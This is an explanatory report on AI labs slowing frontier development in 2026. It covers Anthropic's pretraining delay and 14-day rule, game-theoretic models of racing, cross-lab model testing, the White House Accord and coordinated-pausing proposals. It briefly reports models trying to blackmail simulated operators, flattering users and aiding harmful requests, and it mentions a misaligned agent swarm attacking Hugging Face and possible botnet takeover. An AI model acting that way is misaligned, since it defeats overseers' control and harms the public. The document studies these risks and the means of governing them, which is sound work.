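Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day pretraining begins, as a commentator for the newsletter techtrenches.dev objected. The commentator makes a similar complaint about the 14-day rule, because Amodei's essay doesn't name anyone who will check which jobs use a new model. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

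The commentator still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus it filed on 26 October, for which it is legally liable, already mentioned a decision to delay pretraining by more than a month. This makes it fairly credible that there was a delay. It is harder to check exactly how long the delay was, or whether the company would otherwise have been ready in November.

The share price doesn't show how much the delay cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't panic, but index funds also had to buy the stock at that day's close because it was joining MSCI's global indexes.

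Anthropic's best answer to how it can be checked is that outside evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside the company with what it calls employee-like access. They might be able to confirm a training date if Anthropic let them see the schedule and publish their findings. However, Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

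Amodei can reply to the objection about products that he never promised to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down enough to steer safely. A company can sell a finished model and still postpone the next one. He also points to revenue and commercial lead that Anthropic has given up in the past, and he doesn't ask the public to rely on self-regulation alone. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

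This is a reasonable defence against the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't make the delay easier to verify. Common Dreams reported that Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praised the essay but thought people should judge Anthropic by its actions, including its lobbying.

### How much one lab can stop

A six-week delay to one training run probably slows a lab by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used his colleagues' forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate assumes that the company's other research continues, so staff can improve existing models and have a better training recipe by January. Similarly, in August, other OpenAI projects took up most of the chips that had been used for Astra.

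The 14-day rule causes a longer delay in the same model because it applies to each new system. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and all such forecasts are very uncertain. He also works for the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown. Still, the comparison suggests that a short wait for each new system can matter more than a longer wait before one run.

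In 2026 labs could stop particular work quickly when their leaders wanted to. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models within days of an incident, and Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months, giving up some of its lead. The people who made these decisions could reverse them, and none of the decisions held back all of a lab's capability research at once. A longer stop would be harder to sustain. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use when it matters most.

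Amodei's only promise without a time limit is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

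## Why a lab hesitates to slow down alone

A lab that slows down alone takes the losses itself and gives its rivals time to catch up, while much of the benefit goes to the public. All the labs might prefer to slow down together, yet each may refuse to go first. Researchers call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

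### A race to a finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

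A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team expects to gain εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI would now be more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

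If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.25, the leader accepts a 75% chance of disaster.

The table applies the formulas with μ = 2, which means the highest capability a team can have is twice the capability a team gives up to be completely safe.

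| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages are useful for showing what raises risk, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. Risk rises with enmity, and usually with the number of teams. It also tends to rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners.

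Real labs are closest to the last column, since they can test each other's released models. Not all openness is harmful, though. If a lab tells its rivals how capable its next model is, they may hurry, but if it can show them how carefully it is working, they may feel able to work carefully too. The 2013 model leaves this out because its teams can't make or check promises.

### When cooperation pays

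In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, assumed that labs may compete indefinitely to stay ahead rather than race to a finish line. They also assumed that no company has an unassailable lead and that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they conceded that it may not help much because a company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research. To study a bad case, they treated companies as caring only about profit, which they didn't believe.

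Askell and colleagues count a lab as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if it competes on everything else. Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

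Let p be a lab's estimate of the probability that its rival will cooperate. The lab should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone defects, and d if both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive if the lab trusts its rival more, gains more from mutual restraint, loses less when a rival lets it down, gains less from cheating, or fears an all-out race more.

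Some invented numbers show how much these changes can matter. In each cell below, Lab A's payoff comes first.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paced. More trust wouldn't help, because a lab that was certain its rival would pace would still race.

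Suppose the labs agree to pace, and an inspector catches a lab that cheats with probability q. The cheating lab gets 4 if it isn't caught and 1 if it is, perhaps because its rival starts racing again. On average it gets 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its word whenever q is above 1/3. So inspectors can miss many violations and still deter cheating, as long as getting caught removes the gain.

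But the honest lab still needs some trust. If its payoff stays at 0 whenever its rival cheats, it should pace only when p × q is above 1/3. With an inspector who catches half of all cheats, it must think its rival at least two-thirds likely to comply. Early detection can protect the honest lab as well as punish the cheat. If the inspector raises the alarm early enough for the honest lab to rejoin the race and get 1, the two-thirds threshold falls to one half.

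An unsafe lead may also be worth less than labs assume. A company that gets ahead with a model it can't control might be unable to sell it, or might face lawsuits after an accident. Suppose there is no inspector and the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4. A lab that expects its rival to pace now prefers to pace too, since it gets 3 instead of 2, but it still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. It should pace if it thinks the probability that its rival will pace is above 1/2. In practice, better evidence about the dangers could partly replace enforcement, but a rumour that one lab had secretly started a large run could still lead every lab to race.

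Labs also compete repeatedly, releasing new models every few months. This makes cooperation easier because a lab that cheats can expect the others to retaliate in later rounds. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the competition more like a one-off game. If so, labs should find it easier to cooperate before AI can build its own successors than afterwards.

### How close the labs are

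Labs slowed down alone in 2026, so racing can't always be the better choice. Some of the delays also served the lab's own interests. Anthropic, for example, delayed pretraining partly to protect its intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A lab would want that protection even if it didn't care about the public. The delays were also short, so they set the labs back less than a year-long delay would have.

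How long a lab can delay without being overtaken depends on its lead. Amodei estimates that the top American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which would support his argument that his own six-week delay was a serious sacrifice. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his estimate that these labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

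The year's events support the first estimate. In June, Axios put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), mainly because Anthropic had focused early on business customers, but thought the lead could be fleeting. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and recovered with Claude Opus 5.5. In mid-November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about a month, and claimed first place on an index of coding agents.

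Customers also move quickly to new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If rivals kept to their schedules, a model released six weeks late could lose nearly a quarter of its best-selling period. A delay to pretraining should shorten that period less, because the lab can make up some of the time before release.

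Both papers expect labs to take the most risk when competition is close. Close competition also helps to explain why Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own, while Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait could use up Anthropic's whole lead.

### What investors can do

According to Yeni Safak, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. It also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a further warning that the wider industry might not adopt similar protections. These warnings are only weak evidence that executives expect to lose much.

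Mowshowitz criticised the prospectus because, on his reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators in even if no other lab did, but would pace its research only if the rest of the industry did. Anthropic also claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI. The 14-day rule, which it announced five weeks after filing, goes slightly further than he expected, but it is a small restriction on work the company has told investors it depends on.

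Shareholders can't vote Amodei out, since he and his co-founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes, but shareholders can sell their shares. A lower share price would make employees' stock worth less and raising money more expensive. Amodei also hopes that lenders will come to rate the company as investment grade, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and lenders like predictable income.

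The computing contracts probably put more pressure on a lab than its shareholders do. According to figures from The Tech Portal, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and has since raised about $105 billion more through its listing and a private sale of shares. It can therefore afford a delay of several months, but a long one would be much harder because customers pay according to use, while many of the computing bills are fixed in advance and grow over time.

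Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the success of Anthropic's listing put more pressure on OpenAI to list. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. If OpenAI lists in 2027, it will have to make a similar request of investors.

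But investors also have reasons to want caution. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Askell and colleagues thought this kind of shared loss would encourage cooperation. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies should care about it more than one who owns shares only in the leading one.

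### Keeping staff

Researchers can leave more easily than a company can cancel a contract for chips. Many want to work on the best models with plenty of compute, so a lab that stopped large training runs for a year might lose people, along with their knowledge, to one that didn't. Anthropic listed failing to keep key staff among its risks. Its employees could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, which makes leaving easier.

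But some staff want their lab to slow down. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September over the danger from AI, and on the day of the listing he stood outside its headquarters calling for a ban on self-improving systems. People like him may leave a lab that races too openly and may be drawn to one that slows down. Labs compete for both kinds of employee, and none of the 2026 pauses lasted long enough to show which kind would leave in greater numbers.

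### Believing that your own lab is the careful one

Anthropic's founders told Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* that they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. They also believed that safety research required building advanced models. In its prospectus, the company suggested that it was best placed to deal with AI's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

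Executives may say such things to win customers, but Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their concern. Sincerity doesn't remove the problem, because a lab that thinks its rivals are careless will fear their success more. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity.

In the two-lab example, suppose an unsafe lead is worth 2, but each lab thinks the other is reckless and so values pacing alone at −2 instead of 0. Each should now pace only if it thinks the probability that the other will pace is above 3/4, up from 1/2. Two labs that both worry about safety could therefore race because neither trusts the other to be careful.

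In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. Askell and colleagues cited this promise as a way to avoid a harmful race. But OpenAI would have to agree that the rival was careful enough, and Anthropic's founders started their company because they disagreed with OpenAI about what being careful required.

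### A race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A lab that builds AI carefully can publish safety methods for others to adopt and risk analyses that can help the public oversee the industry. It can also attract people who care about its good practices, which gives other labs a reason to copy those practices.

Amodei's best example is recruiting. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. The argument fits the worked example, because a lab that loses good candidates by cutting corners gains less from racing.

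Amodei admits that the strategy involves a conflict. Leading gives a lab more influence over the others, but it also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the strategy still works for a lab that is behind, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races. They may copy its safety practices, but they also hurry to match its models. He considers Anthropic's own practices far from adequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade, especially if a lab can set an example without having the best models. He likes the recruiting story, but says that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care much about, which could lead other companies to overestimate its importance. Liron Shapira, a commentator whom Albergotti quotes, objects that when a lab known for its concern about safety builds AI, it makes doing so seem acceptable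 for everyone.

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. Other leading labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic introduced its own in 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In September 2026, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic was having trouble with the quality of its models at the time, according to Mowshowitz. This is some evidence that a lab doesn't need a clear lead to influence others, though OpenAI had its own reason to act after the Hugging Face attack.

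But a framework is easy to publish and can be weakened later. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. When it released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025, it had not defined the next level in the detail it had promised. The company told Obsolete that a later version of the policy had replaced the commitment. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause. If rivals copy Anthropic's stricter commitments, they may also copy its decisions to weaken them.

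To settle the argument, we would need to know whether rivals copy practices that slow them down. Amodei could help by listing the practices that recruits mentioned, with dates. Outsiders could then check whether other labs changed soon afterwards, though they would also have to rule out other causes, such as a new law or a public scandal.

The harm Mowshowitz describes is harder to measure. His claim would be supported if rivals regularly brought forward their training runs or bought more chips after an Anthropic release. Google's reorganisation in August came after it had fallen behind in coding, where Anthropic was strong. But OpenAI was also ahead of Google, so Google might have hurried just as much without Anthropic.

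The 14-day rule is a better test, because it could reduce a lab's lead. On the day Amodei announced it, OpenAI asked every frontier lab to commit to giving up superintelligence rather than lose control of it. techtrenches.dev points out that OpenAI's post had no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. It was too early to expect OpenAI to copy the rule that day. If OpenAI or Google adopts a similar wait during 2027 without a law requiring it, Amodei will have much better evidence than he has now.

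## What rival labs have already done together

Labs can copy each other's safety practices without any contact, but since 2023 they have also acted together by exchanging warnings, testing each other's models and signing several sets of promises. They have never publicly agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, but it was not binding. No lab paused, and Musk announced his own lab, xAI, four months later.

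Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He has a point about alignment research, but the labs could also have used six months to work out how to check on one another. They still had no way to do that when the pressure to slow down returned in 2026.

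In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In early 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Outsiders can't tell how much information the members have shared since.

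The same July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The commitments included testing models internally and externally before release, protecting model weights from theft and sharing information about risks. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. None of these promises was legally binding.

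In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because some may have had good security that they didn't describe in public. But a rival relying on public evidence couldn't have confirmed that the promise was kept.

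At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and every company chose its own thresholds.

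METR later counted 12 companies with published frameworks. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and didn't finish it until August 2025. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against standards from other high-risk industries, which are demanding for a new field, and gave them between 8% and 35%. Still, the Seoul commitments produced a set of documents that outsiders could compare, which the 2023 commitments had not.

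### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results on 27 August.

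Anthropic put OpenAI's models in simulated situations to see whether they would help with misuse, flatter users or act against the people in charge of them. It found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including simulated ones about biological weapons. All the models except o3 tended somewhat to agree with users too readily, and models from both labs sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators.

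OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, invented facts, scheming and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules). Claude was good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but it was easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions likely to make a model invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

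When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both published some results that were unflattering to themselves. The comparison between their models is less reliable, because each lab knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on them. The labs also gave up little, since the models were already on sale and neither lab had to show the other its weights, its training methods or an unreleased model. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic hadn't tested.

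The two companies were in a commercial dispute at the time. WIRED reported in early August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A small, well-defined safety project can evidently survive such a dispute. It's less certain that a larger one would, especially if it gave a competitor access to models still in training.

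### Warnings about copying

By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. Labs often do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when a developer uses a competitor's model as the teacher without permission, and the three companies worry that Chinese labs are imitating their chatbots this way.

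Sharing information helps because someone blocked from copying one lab's model can try another's. If Anthropic spots a suspicious pattern of requests and describes it to OpenAI and Google, they can look for the same pattern among their own customers. All three benefit even if they trust each other very little. The companies haven't published any agreement, so outsiders don't know exactly what they exchange, whether any of them must keep sharing, or how many copying attempts they have stopped.

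Labs could use a similar channel to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. But reporting someone who copies its models protects a lab's lead, while reporting its own accident may embarrass it or delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed hacking by their models in July 2026, but nothing public shows whether either had warned the other privately.

### The employees' letter

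On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, employees of several rival labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,100 signatures by then, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and later passed 1,300. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask for a pause. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that they wanted the tools ready before anyone needed them.

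Many of the signers were senior. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. But the statement didn't commit their companies to anything. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. A month earlier, it had called on the major labs to consider a coordinated pause.

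The signers also disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave on their own. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that many people in the labs want the option of slowing down together, but it doesn't show when they would agree to use it.

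### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In September Amodei, the head of a lab, proposed a joint slowdown because of recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. He thought that within six to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

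Amodei proposed three steps, which he said the world need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get employee-like access, check safety practices and report incidents | Each lab can act alone | Assessors are working inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democracies set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | Rival labs, with government support | Some joint promises on standards, but no limits |
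| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments | No agreed limits |

The law firm Holland & Knight describes how the second step might work. If a model showed a particular ability, such as exploiting software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, the lab would have to meet agreed alignment requirements before developing or deploying the model further. Labs could also limit the compute they use for training, restrict how they structure training runs, or limit the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult, and suggested government mediation or waivers of competition law.

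Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI. Outsiders could later check whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise, but it concerned the one step that requires no agreement between labs. Even so, these public statements have since led to a lawsuit.

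### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
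- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mark Zuckerberg welcomed the accord because the leaders of every major American lab had signed it. That breadth is its main advantage over an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had already promised to let outside evaluators in.

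The accord doesn't create a common auditor or require a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts the freedom to choose an auditor as a strength, because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But a company could choose a lenient auditor, and audits that used different methods would be hard to compare.

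The accord is also not legally enforceable as an agreement, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, might still punish a company that broke its public promises. A case over a promise of "robust" controls would be hard to bring, because people can disagree about what "robust" means. It would be easier to bring one against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor.

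The signatories have since made some promises easier to check by setting deadlines. They agreed on these after meeting administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place by 31 December. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker promise to "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

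None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a lab may train the next one, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still develop AI as fast as its chips allowed.

### The Paris Call

OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The other signatories included Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both this declaration and the White House Accord.

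Governments published slightly different versions of the Paris declaration. The Canadian version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), lists six countries and ten companies and describes the declaration as open to new signatories. The Dutch version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. Unlike the Canadian version, it names verification among the areas that need immediate results.

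Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover models like those that attacked Hugging Face before they were released. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They promised less about serious incidents, recognising only the value of sharing information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

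The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. A coordinated pause would need a shutdown mechanism, but the labs would still have to agree when to use it.

### What the labs have actually shared

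The table separates cooperation that has happened from arrangements that labs have only promised or proposed.

| What is shared | Already happened | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Warnings about attempts to copy models | Common reporting and early warning of serious incidents |
| Testing | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models | Comparable evaluation methods and a public repository of tests and results |
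| Standards | Companies published safety frameworks, each with its own thresholds | Joint technical standards and best practices |
| Limits on pace | None | The 2023 pause, Amodei's second step and the proposals of November 2026 |

The labs have cooperated most readily where they had little to lose. Catching copiers protects all of them, and testing a released model reveals few secrets. A limit on pace, however, would reduce the leading lab's advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some RL work in August 2026, but each announced its own decision, and nothing public suggests they had agreed to stop together.

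The labs came closest to a joint limit in Seoul, where they promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. But each company could choose its own threshold, so a test result that stopped one might not stop another. Each could also revise its framework later, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

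## Agreeing what to limit and how to measure it

For a joint limit to hold better than the Seoul commitments, rival labs would have to agree beforehand on which activity stops, what triggers the stop, what must happen before work resumes, and who decides whether that has happened.

An agreement that leaves one of these out can fail even if everyone means to keep it. In September 2026 OpenAI paused work on its most capable models until it was confident in its new safeguards. Its executives could judge for themselves when they were confident. If Anthropic had paused on the same terms, whichever company became confident first would have gained weeks on the other, and nobody could have said whether it had broken the agreement.

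Labs would also have to choose whether to limit how capable a model may be or how fast capability may rise. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by an international body with powers of inspection. It didn't propose a unit for measuring that growth. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level, which means someone would still have to specify the level.

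### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of GovAI, proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that a dangerous test result at one lab should stop related work at the others. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause related work of their own.
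4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

A model "fails" by showing a dangerous ability, so it may fail by being very good at hacking.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In a stricter version, labs agree to pause under stated conditions, and could put that agreement in a contract. In the third, a single auditor tests all the labs' models, and the labs agree to all pause if any model fails. In the fourth, a government requires the tests and pauses by law. In all but the last, labs would need to take care not to breach competition law.

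The scheme addresses the fear of slowing down alone, because a lab that finds something alarming can report it without giving its rivals several months to pull ahead. A contract makes the scheme more credible than public pressure does, although a court might take longer to hear a case than a lab takes to train another model. A shared auditor helps more, because every lab then faces the same test and no lab assesses itself.

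But the scheme also makes each mistake more disruptive. Suppose five labs each produce four harmless models a year, and the tests wrongly fail 2% of them. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, and each false alarm would stop all five labs. Making the tests harder to fail would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous models through. A lab also has less reason to search hard for dangerous abilities if finding one stops its own work, which is another argument for the auditor.

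### Amodei's five principles

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress make the rules. He named five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever it began training the model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would also test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants the government to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

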